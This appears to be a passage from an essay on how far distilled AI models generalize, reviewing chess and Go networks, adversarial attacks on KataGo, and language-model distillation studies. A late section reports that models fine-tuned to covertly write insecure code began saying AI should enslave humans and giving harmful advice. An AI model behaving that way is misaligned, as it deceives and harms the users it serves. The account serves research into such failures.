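Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first search used no network and simulated 10,000 games per move. They trained a network on 100,000 of its moves, then on three more batches from positions that the network reached in its own play. Without searching, the final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. A search guided by the network beat the original search in 97 per cent of games, while a search with twice as many simulations and no network won only 56 per cent.

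After the first batch, the network's top move differed from the search's in nearly half of positions. A slightly better network could play as well as the search, so many of those differences cannot have mattered much. Tests that count how often a network picks the same move as a search therefore understate the network's strength.

Expert iteration has the same structure as amplification, with the search corresponding to the amplified overseer and the network to the distilled model. The main difference is that a game has a result that can expose errors, while amplification has no such check. In Hex, the simulated games ran to the end, so the search evaluated moves using actual wins and losses. Go and chess programs of this kind also train the network to predict who will win, so a later loss can correct the network if it overrates a position.

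A game also supplies many of its own training questions, because the positions a search examines are a few moves beyond positions the program has reached. This partly meets the requirement that training cover every subquestion, but only for positions that arise in self-play.

### What the network knows and what search adds

Christiano's example of distillation was AlphaGo Zero. Its successor AlphaZero, which also played chess, shows how much skill the network has without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The ratings below can be compared with one another but not with human ratings.

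| Program | Network proposing a move | Network judging who is winning | Network with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The search in the last column ran 400 simulations per move. By the usual rating formula, AlphaZero's move-proposing network would score about 2 points in 100 games against the full program, and Leela's about 4. The network alone plays competently, but search makes it much stronger even after it has trained on millions of games.

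*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as reaching grandmaster level without search. The paper's own match is weak evidence for this, because the network won five games against a single player rated above 2100, well below a grandmaster. But a distilled network can clearly hold more skill than AlphaZero's did.

Developers can also distill a search just once. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, the strongest chess program, to rate every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, and trained a network on the 15 billion ratings. The network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament it reached 2299, while Stockfish, with the same time limit it had for the training ratings, reached 2711. With that gap, the network would score 8 or 9 points in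 100 games against Stockfish.

One chess network trained on search results coped well with new positions of a familiar kind. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in training.

### Shuffled starts and impossible boards

In the chess variant Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The rules hardly change, but memorized openings become useless, so players have to rely on general principles.

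Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied how a network plays from such starts and on other unfamiliar boards. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as a board with three white queens. The removed positions made up less than half a per cent of the data. They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed and on others further from normal play.

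| Board | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish's first choice (%) | Among Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Two bishops on the same colour of square | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

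The network could clearly apply what it had learned about how the pieces move to boards it had never seen. Even its illegal moves were often near misses. In puzzles of the excluded kinds, all four of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its king to capture. The network handled pinned pieces correctly in the other 338 cases.

The quality of the network's moves fell much further, although the percentages need careful interpretation. Several opening moves are usually about equally good, which lowers agreement with Stockfish's first choice, and so few moves are available at the start that almost any sensible one is in the top ten. Puzzles are a better comparison because each has only one good line of play. The network solved 58.8 per cent of ordinary puzzles and 54.7 per cent of those with excluded positions, a small drop.

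On the boards crowded with knights, the network chose moves about as well as a random player would, assuming a typical board of this kind has about 70 legal moves. Random play would then match Stockfish's first choice 1.4 per cent of the time and one of its top ten moves 14 per cent of the time. White probably has many winning moves on such boards, so the network might still win some of these games, but there is no sign that its training helped it choose.

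Whole games show a loss between these extremes. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play 500 games of each variant against the five weakest settings of Stockfish, numbered 0 to 4. In ordinary chess it finished between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960 it finished between levels 0 and 1. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it finished last, behind a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant. It still won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and, judging by the table of results, 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 for Black, which seems to be the total for both colours.)

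Against people and programs on Lichess, the network did almost as well in Chess960, where it was rated above 42.9 per cent of players, as in ordinary chess, where it was rated above 48.5 per cent. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose strength on shuffled boards because they rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start. This fits the finding that strong players do worse outside their own openings. A distilled model can therefore look more adaptable than it is if developers compare it only with people who have the same weakness.

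### Skill that the model has but does not use

A network may also play badly on an unfamiliar board because it has wrongly inferred what kind of game it is in. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models to predict the next character in written records of 16 million human games, so they learned from people's moves rather than from a search. He then had them play Stockfish at its weakest setting, in 5,000 games from the normal start and 5,000 that began with 20 random moves.

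| Games | Larger model's win rate (%) | Smaller model's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6 | 49.6 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| After 20 random moves, with adjustment | 43.2 | 31.3 |

Random moves can leave either side in a lost position, but that alone should have moved the win rates towards 50 per cent, not far below it. Karvonen suspected that the models were predicting what bad players would do next, because a game that opens with random moves looks like one between bad players. He had found that the models' internal activity reflects the players' skill, and a simple classifier he trained on this signal labelled 99.4 per cent of the random-start games as low-skill.

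Karvonen averaged a model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activity during play. On random boards, this recovered about half of the larger model's loss. In ordinary games, it raised that model's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. The remaining loss on random boards probably reflects real unfamiliarity.

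The adjustment worked much like the hint in the radiation experiment, where people knew a useful story but did not apply it. A model that learns only from one amplified overseer should be less prone to this failure, since all its training answers aim at the same standard. But developers would probably start from a language model trained on human writing of every quality, and a strangely worded question might then get a worse answer than the model could give.

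### Opponents that look for weak spots

All these tests used boards that researchers chose in advance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained a program to find positions that would defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself and training its network to imitate its own search. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, making only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see inside the network.

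The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule limiting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. This attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. A visit is one step of search, and Go programs of this kind become superhuman at roughly 64 visits per move.

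| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Yet KataGo's network typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often corrected this estimate only one move before it lost the ring. Its judgement of such positions was almost totally wrong, and a system that used a slower procedure only when the network's confidence was low would have missed them.

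More search helped KataGo but did not fix the weakness. It still lost most games at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. A likely reason is that the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe when it can't be saved, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture. An amplified overseer has the same limit when every copy of the model omits the harbour tunnel.

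Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an enormous advantage.

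These win rates measure what a determined opponent can achieve, not how often KataGo goes wrong by chance. People, many of them professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Nobody is likely to exploit a transit model's weaknesses this way. However, developers who judged KataGo by its ordinary games would not have known about its weakness.

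### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

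Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses by training new attackers against each one (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

| Repair | New attacker's win rate | KataGo's or the new program's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| More added positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
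| A new program with a different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

In the second kind of repair, the researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this nine times. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it had just trained on and kept beating the earlier ones, but it still lost to new attackers. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train that KataGo.

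Almost all the successful attackers still used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues found that these differences were subtle to human players, who could deal with one ring about as easily as another. KataGo's practice on one ring did not carry over smoothly to others. It seems to have learned something closer to a list of rings than to the general principle that rings are dangerous, which a human novice can learn.

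The one attacker that didn't use the ring pattern got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it recapturing. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Fixing one blind spot is therefore little evidence that others have been fixed.

The third repair used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it judged whether groups were safe by a local method that failed on large ones. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached top human strength with enough search, but ring attacks beat it too. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that plays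 only against itself may never explore positions it would not choose.

The repairs did help. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the unrepaired KataGo almost every time. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program fully. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

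### Averaging several distilled networks

Developers can also change how they distill. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained several new networks, called an ensemble, to copy an agent that had already learned a task, then averaged their outputs. They argue that performance in new settings improves with a larger ensemble and with distillation on as many varied situations from the training settings as possible.

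Their proof concerns symmetry. In one example, a robot arm has to reach a target, and in training its shoulder stands in one of four places around that target, 90 degrees apart. In the test, the shoulder can be at any angle. The right movement relative to the arm is always the same, so the network has to learn to ignore the rotation. The proof uses a bound on how far the ensemble's answer can change when the situation rotates:

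change in answer ≤ κ × C

C depends on the situation but not on the rotation. κ (kappa) is the largest gap between a possible rotation and the nearest one in training. For rotations in a plane, it equals 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle of that gap. With four training positions, the worst test angle is 45 degrees from the nearest one, so κ is about 0.77. With eight, it is 22.5 degrees away, so κ is about 0.39. The possible error therefore shrinks steadily as training covers more angles.

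The bound holds only for an infinite number of infinitely wide networks, each trained on every example in every training rotation. Real networks meet none of these conditions, but Weltevrede and colleagues also ran experiments without them and report that an ensemble distilled on varied data did significantly better in new settings than the agent it had copied. The extra networks add little computation because the agent needs to learn the task only once.

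For a distilled transit model, the symmetry result applies to the city whose river runs north to south when every river in training ran east to west, but not to the port, since no rotation turns an inland city into one with a harbour. Averaging would probably not help with the port either. Go programs with different networks and separate training all misjudged rings, so several models distilled from the same inland questions would probably all leave out the tunnel. Varied training data could help, but only if some of it involved building under water.

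## Do language models trained on worked answers generalize beyond them?

Language models trained on worked answers usually also improve on harder questions of the same kind. They often fail, though, when a question looks familiar but follows different rules. They tend to do better on new problems when they can work through them in steps, which the distilled model in iterated amplification does not do. Training on a narrow set of answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

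### Three kinds of distillation

In the most common kind of distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a large set of questions, and developers train a weaker model (the student) to reproduce the answers. The teacher often writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before each answer, so the student learns to imitate the reasoning as well as the answers.

Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, automatic thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the names to Stanovich and West and warns against treating the two as sharply separate parts of the mind. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the terms to language models in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. For System 2 distillation, they had a model answer questions by a slow method, then trained it to give the same answers without the steps in between.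 They compared this to a driver who has to concentrate on a new route but can drive it without thinking after enough trips.

The researchers tried four slow methods on five tasks. In one method, Branch-Solve-Merge, the model judges an answer by listing the criteria, judging the answer on each one separately, and combining the results. The researchers had no supplied correct answers, so for questions with a single answer, they ran the slow method several times and kept only the questions on which the results mostly agreed.

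The trained models gave better fast answers than before, with less computation than the slow methods. The training worked for ignoring irrelevant or biased material in a question, for rephrasing a question before answering it, and for judging other models' answers. It failed for complex mathematics that needs a chain of thought. The check for agreement also can't catch an error that the slow method makes every time. If the slow method always leaves out the harbour tunnel, its answers agree and go into the training set.

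On-policy distillation addresses a different problem. A student that trains only on a teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. When it answers alone, each word follows from words it has written itself, so one slip can leave it in the middle of an argument unlike any the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes its own attempt. At each point the teacher gives its probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces, which for one attempt is

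error = sum over words of D(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the teacher assigns "tunnel" a probability of 0.8 and "bridge" 0.2, while the student assigns each 0.5, then D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced the method for language models, and *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers have used it. The teacher does not have to be a stronger model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher sees the question and the correct solution, while the student sees only the question. This can work because, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model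 can sometimes judge reasoning better than it can write it.

System 2 distillation is the closest of these to iterated amplification. In both, copies of the model work out answers slowly, and the model is trained to give those answers at once, with no stronger model and no answer key. Branch-Solve-Merge also splits the question into parts, as amplification does. The main differences are that no human chooses the parts or weighs the replies, and that Yu and colleagues did not repeat the cycle with the improved model as the helper. On-policy self-distillation also trains a copy without help to imitate a copy with help, but the help is a correct solution, and amplification is meant for questions where nobody has one.

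Most experiments on how far language models generalize beyond their training use answers written by people or by a teacher model. Only a few of them test training on answers compressed from a slower process.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers want to train a model on questions people can answer and then rely on it for questions they can't. In 2024 two groups studied this by training models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones.

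Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three models on the same hard questions: one with no training on the task, one trained on easy questions and one trained on hard questions. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training the easy training gave:

gap recovered = (easy − untrained) ÷ (hard − untrained)

If a model got 50 per cent of college questions right before training, 60 per cent after training on college questions, and 58 per cent after training on high-school questions, training on the easier questions would have recovered 80 per cent of the gap.

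Easy training usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent across four sets of questions, from school science to general knowledge, and six ways of rating difficulty. The main model, Llama-2-70b, often needed only eight or ten examples in its prompt, and training it further on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the four sets. On the fourth, school mathematics problems, easy training did worse.

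The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On a test of college science and mathematics, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74 per cent of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57 per cent. A third-grade science question shares almost no content with a college physics problem, so even 57 per cent is surprising if the examples work by teaching content.

Hase and colleagues concluded that they don't. The model had already learned a lot of science from its earlier training text, and a few easy examples prompted it to use that knowledge. The general's story and the hint did something similar for people faced with the radiation problem. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on material it had never seen. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the test questions, which are public, had appeared in the model's earlier training. And a model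 that recovers much of the gap doesn't necessarily answer hard questions well. Accuracy fell as questions got harder on every measure they used.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 with models trained on all five levels. A model with 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answered 32.2 per cent of a mixed test correctly after the easy training and 35.4 per cent after the full training. With other training data, the two scores differed by less than a percentage point.

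The scores by level are less encouraging. One smaller model trained on easy problems got 44.1 per cent of easy test problems right but only 14.9 per cent of hard ones. A similar model trained on every level got 13.7 per cent of the hard ones right. Training on easy problems did not lower the smaller model's score on hard ones, mainly because it did badly on them either way.

Sun and colleagues also trained a second model, an evaluator, to check solutions step by step, again on easy problems only. They found that checking carried over to hard problems better than solving did. The 34-billion-parameter model scored about 25 or 32 per cent, depending on the training data, when it wrote one solution to each problem, and 52.5 per cent when it wrote 1,024 and the evaluator weighed them. Further training the smaller model with the evaluator helped less. Its score rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent on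 easy problems but only from 14.9 to 16.0 on hard ones, which is about three more problems out of some 260.

If judging does generalize further than solving, that helps in the transit example, where the model learns to say which of two designs is better. But the overseer also asks the model for cost estimates and lists of risks, and producing those is closer to solving.

Two studies from 2026 used small artificial problems, where researchers can control difficulty exactly, and got opposite results. Both used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a network on problems that took at most four steps, then tested it on problems of up to eight and up to eleven steps. The network handled these too, as predicted by the paper's theory, which requires the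 training data to include enough simple problems.

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model was given a function and its output and had to find the input number. On the training problems, it learned to work backwards through the function, which is efficient. On harder problems in exactly the same format, it dropped this method and guessed all the digits at once. Unlike this model, the experts in Schraagen's cola study kept an orderly method in an unfamiliar area, although they lost the details.

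### Familiar questions with altered rules

Another way to test how far a skill transfers is to keep the task but change a rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, so that 27 + 35 makes 63. They invented a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. They also asked whether chess openings were legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting places, and where to put the fingers for a chord on a retuned guitar.

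A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the usual versions, even though the prompts stated the new rules. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

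People also slow down in base 9, but someone who understands carrying can get the sum right with a minute and a pencil. The models, too, had room to write out their steps. However, the comparison is less favourable to people than Wu and colleagues suggest. They cite Singley and Anderson for the claim that people adapt flexibly to new tasks, but the secretaries in that work had trouble with a version of Emacs in which only the key commands were new.

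These models are now several generations old, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do, but the design is still useful. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used it in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it is rewarded for correct results.

In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, training on compass directions such as "northeast" and being tested on "left" and "slightly right". In other tests, Chu and colleagues changed only what the model saw, switching from black suits to red or from New York to other cities. All the models started from the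 same version of Llama-3.2, which had already received a little supervised training, and each method got the same amount of computing.

| Task | What changed | Score before (%) | After supervised training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | Value of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as pictures | Value of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
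| Streets described in words | Type of direction | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets shown as pictures | Type of direction | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards shown as pictures | Colour of suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets shown as pictures | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Supervised training left the model worse than it started in every row. A loss of navigational skill cannot explain the fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, because a model that picked directions at random would do better. The model probably went on answering "north" when the rules called for "left", which looks like negative transfer.

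The title claims more than the experiments can prove. They cover two tasks and one fairly small model, and a score of 15 per cent on the card task is low. The model trained with rewards could also try again after a checking program identified its errors, and it generalized better the more tries it had. When supervised training uses only one rule, a model can learn to produce the right answers without using the stated rule. Training on several rules might have prevented this, though Chu and colleagues did not test it. They did find that reinforcement learning worked only after some supervised training had taught the model to follow instructions, and that it could not restore generalization in a model that had already had too much supervised training.

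Later papers attribute poor generalization more to the choice of training examples than to imitation itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised training examples, and notes that small models trained on a stronger model's answers can reason better than models trained with reinforcement learning. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models that imitated expert solutions scored highest on the training problems but did worse on new tests. This is probably because expert solutions skip steps or justify an answer the writer already knew, and the models learn these shortcuts. The paper's own method scored lower on the training problems but higher on new tests.

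This matters for amplification, at least in its simplest form, where the model learns to imitate the overseer's answers. Suppose every transit question in training counted costs over 30 years, and a council then asks about costs over five. A model that had learned the way Chu's supervised model did might still answer for 30 years, in the right format and with no sign that it had ignored the change. The overseer's worked breakdowns also resemble expert solutions, because a human who already knows which facts matter may give a verdict that leaves out the step a learner needs.

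### Students that learn to use tools

A student model can also learn a way of finding answers instead of the answers. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used a teacher model with 32 billion parameters that solved problems by searching Wikipedia and writing short programs. Some students were trained to copy the whole sequence of thinking, acting and reading the result. Others copied the teacher's written reasoning without tools.

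All of them were trained on two kinds of question, factual and mathematical, and then tested on six other kinds, including questions that require combining three facts, arithmetic with very large numbers, and olympiad problems. The table shows average scores for the student model with 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Two practised kinds (%) | Six other kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training, written reasoning | 50.7 | 22.1 |
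| Student trained on written reasoning | 44.3 | 22.2 |
| Student before training, with tools | 34.6 | 16.7 |
| Student trained on the use of tools | 51.2 | 27.7 |
| The same, with better examples and a vote among eight attempts at each step | 54.8 | 30.5 |
| Teacher, with tools | 62.8 | 40.4 |

Training on written reasoning did not help with other kinds of question and lowered scores on the practised ones. Nearly all of that drop came from the factual questions, where the score fell from 38.6 to 26.8 per cent. Kang and colleagues note that small models trained this way tend to make up facts. A student model trained to copy arguments that depend on dates it doesn't know learns to make up dates.

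Training on tools raised scores by nearly 17 points on the practised kinds of test and by 11 on six others. Looking something up works for any fact, so the skill carries over to questions with new facts. A theory of shared elements would explain the gains this way, with searching as the shared element. But the six other tests were not very far from the practised ones, since all were factual or mathematical and each had a close relative in the training set. Kang and colleagues say that the method doesn't directly improve the student models' core reasoning.

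### From one subject to another

Some of the 2026 studies test transfer between subjects. *SimpleOPD* (2026) used on-policy distillation on mathematics alone, then tested the student model on science. Its score rose from 38.6 to 41.1 on a set of physics problems and from 1.7 to 5.0 on a set of research questions, and it gained slightly on two other tests. Training only on mathematics therefore did not lower the model's science scores. However, the gains are small, and the study doesn't compare them with the effect of the same amount of training on something else, a comparison that reduced the apparent transfer from chess and music. The model may have learned some mathematics that physics needs, or may just have learned to keep reasoning for longer.

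*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) trained student models on abstract reasoning puzzles with no real-world content, then tested them on realistic tasks. In one set of 16 students with the same teacher, 13 outscored it. The best scored 81.73, against 77.07 for the teacher and 71.98 for the student before training. A student can evidently go beyond what it copies, as Hubinger thought a distilled model might. But the gains came mostly from a few tests, so averaging over tasks makes the skill look more general than it is.

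Many papers test models on unfamiliar questions only to show that a new method beats an old one. In *Probing to Refine* (2026), for example, student models outscored those trained by a rival method on four sets of questions outside their training, by an average of 4.89 points for one student model and 3.28 for another. These margins can help a developer choose between the two methods, but they don't measure how much accuracy either student lost when the questions were unfamiliar.

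### Answers at once and answers after reasoning

Amplification distinguishes a trained network's quick answer from the answer it reaches after working through the problem, but most of the evidence so far mixes the two. Hase and colleagues tested quick answers, since their model picked among the choices on science questions without writing anything. Yu and colleagues also tested quick answers, after training their model to give them. The mathematics and tool studies, and Chu and colleagues' retries, let the model work through the problem before answering. Distillation in those studies teaches the model to carry out a slow procedure, whereas in amplification it is supposed to replace one.

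*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reach the right answer when its reasoning breaks off early. On reasoning tests they had not trained on, two small models trained this way did better than the original models when they had little room to reason. With plenty of room, they did about as well. So the ability to get by with less reasoning does carry over to new questions, at least those of a similar type. The study picked the version of each model that performed best across its tests, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would for a version chosen in advance.

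Working in steps seems to help with unfamiliar questions. Chu and colleagues varied how many tries their card-playing model had while keeping total computation the same. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score under the new card values by about half a point with one try and about six points with ten. Hase and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks that could repeat their computation when answering did better on problems longer than any in their training.

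However, writing out reasoning steps does not guarantee that a model will generalize. Hase and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning but still struggled with simple math problems that needed more steps than its training examples.

On balance, this suggests that the slow overseer in amplification handles new questions better than the fast distilled model. The overseer can ask for a second attempt or break the question down further, while the distilled model gives a single, immediate answer. The Go and chess networks were also much weaker without search.

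### The student who practised too much

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known statement of the sceptical view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wanted to explain why models that do very well on difficult tests can still make silly mistakes at work. His example was a model that fixes one bug in a program by introducing a second, then brings back the first when someone points out the second.

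Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more. He also suggested that developers choose training tasks partly with the public tests in mind, which would make test scores a poor guide to anything else.

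The analogy fits some of the evidence well. Chu and colleagues' over-trained model could not adapt even with further training, and the model that went back to guessing digits had practised problems in the same format. The analogy also fits what psychologists have found about people who automatize a skill on a narrow range of cases.

The comparison between the two students has weaknesses as an argument. The second student did well after only 100 hours of practice, so she is probably more talented than the first, and talent would explain her career even if his extra practice did him no harm. Chess players score higher on ability tests for much the same reason. A person who spends 10,000 hours on contests also gives up 10,000 hours of other experience, whereas a language model practises for contests after reading more than any person could. The *SimpleOPD* student model also got slightly better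 at physics after practising only mathematics.

The analogy also assumes that more practice means more repetition of the same problems. But in the studies of people, the benefit came from variety. Sutskever himself describes developers gathering every problem that exists, which sounds closer to varied practice, at least within programming.

### Narrow training that spreads

Training can spread too far. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some said that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a chosen set of questions.

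A control experiment suggests why this happened. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved elsewhere, so the code itself did not cause the spread. The model seems to have learned something more general from the original examples, roughly "I am the sort of assistant that secretly harms users", which explains those examples but not the ones in the control.

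*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the work that followed. Researchers got the same effect by training models from several companies on narrow sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Training a single very small add-on to the network was enough. The affected models could still refuse directly harmful requests, so the training had not just switched off their safeguards.

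The effects of narrow training also spread unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions brought out much worse answers than others after the same narrow training. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on those questions before that training began. Earlier training apparently helps determine which questions the new training affects.

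In these results, the models carried a manner of answering into other subjects, but writing insecure code did not make them better at anything else. The same training set can teach both a manner that can apply to any question and a skill, such as pricing tunnels, that applies only to its own subject. An overseer who works only on transit questions but habitually sides with whoever commissioned the study might produce a model that also sides with the client on medical and legal questions, yet still can't price the harbour tunnel. Checking such a model only on transit, or only for factual mistakes, would miss this.

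### What a model brings to its practice

Two differences between models and people affect how far practice reaches, and each can widen the range or narrow it.

The networks in the 2018 amplification puzzles had no prior training, so everything they could do came from the overseer's answers. A language model has already been trained on engineering reports, geography textbooks and news about over-budget tunnels. A question about a port falls outside the overseer's training set of inland cities, but it may be quite ordinary compared with everything else the model was trained on. If Hase and colleagues are right that a few examples bring out knowledge a model already has, the distilled model may include the harbour tunnel in its answer. It would then be using knowledge that the overseer neither taught nor checked.

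The breadth of a model's pretraining can also work against it when the rules change. Almost all text about addition uses base 10, so a model falls back on the base-10 procedure. Pretraining should therefore help most with questions that are unusual for the overseer but common in the world, and least with questions that resemble common ones but need different answers. A person also brings broad experience to a new skill, but she has read far less than a model, and she has handled objects and lived with the results of her decisions.

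Models can also get extra practice quickly. The runner SF needed more than 200 sessions to build his memory for digits. Kang and colleagues trained their student models on at most 3,000 questions, twice through, on four computer chips. Once a developer knows that a model is weak on ports, she can often fix that much faster than a person could learn the subject. Savings in later learning therefore matter more for models than for people, and a poor first attempt matters less, provided that someone notices the weakness and has reliable answers to train on.

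Because models can practise so easily, it is also easy to give them too much practice of the wrong kind. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, more supervised training on one rule made the model worse under the other, and at some point reinforcement learning could no longer repair it. A person bored by hundreds of similar examples would stop or look for something new, but a training program runs until someone ends it. Unlike a coach, developers can save a copy of the model before each round of practice, test the model afterwards on questions unlike the ones it practised, and go back to the saved copy if the model has become too narrow.
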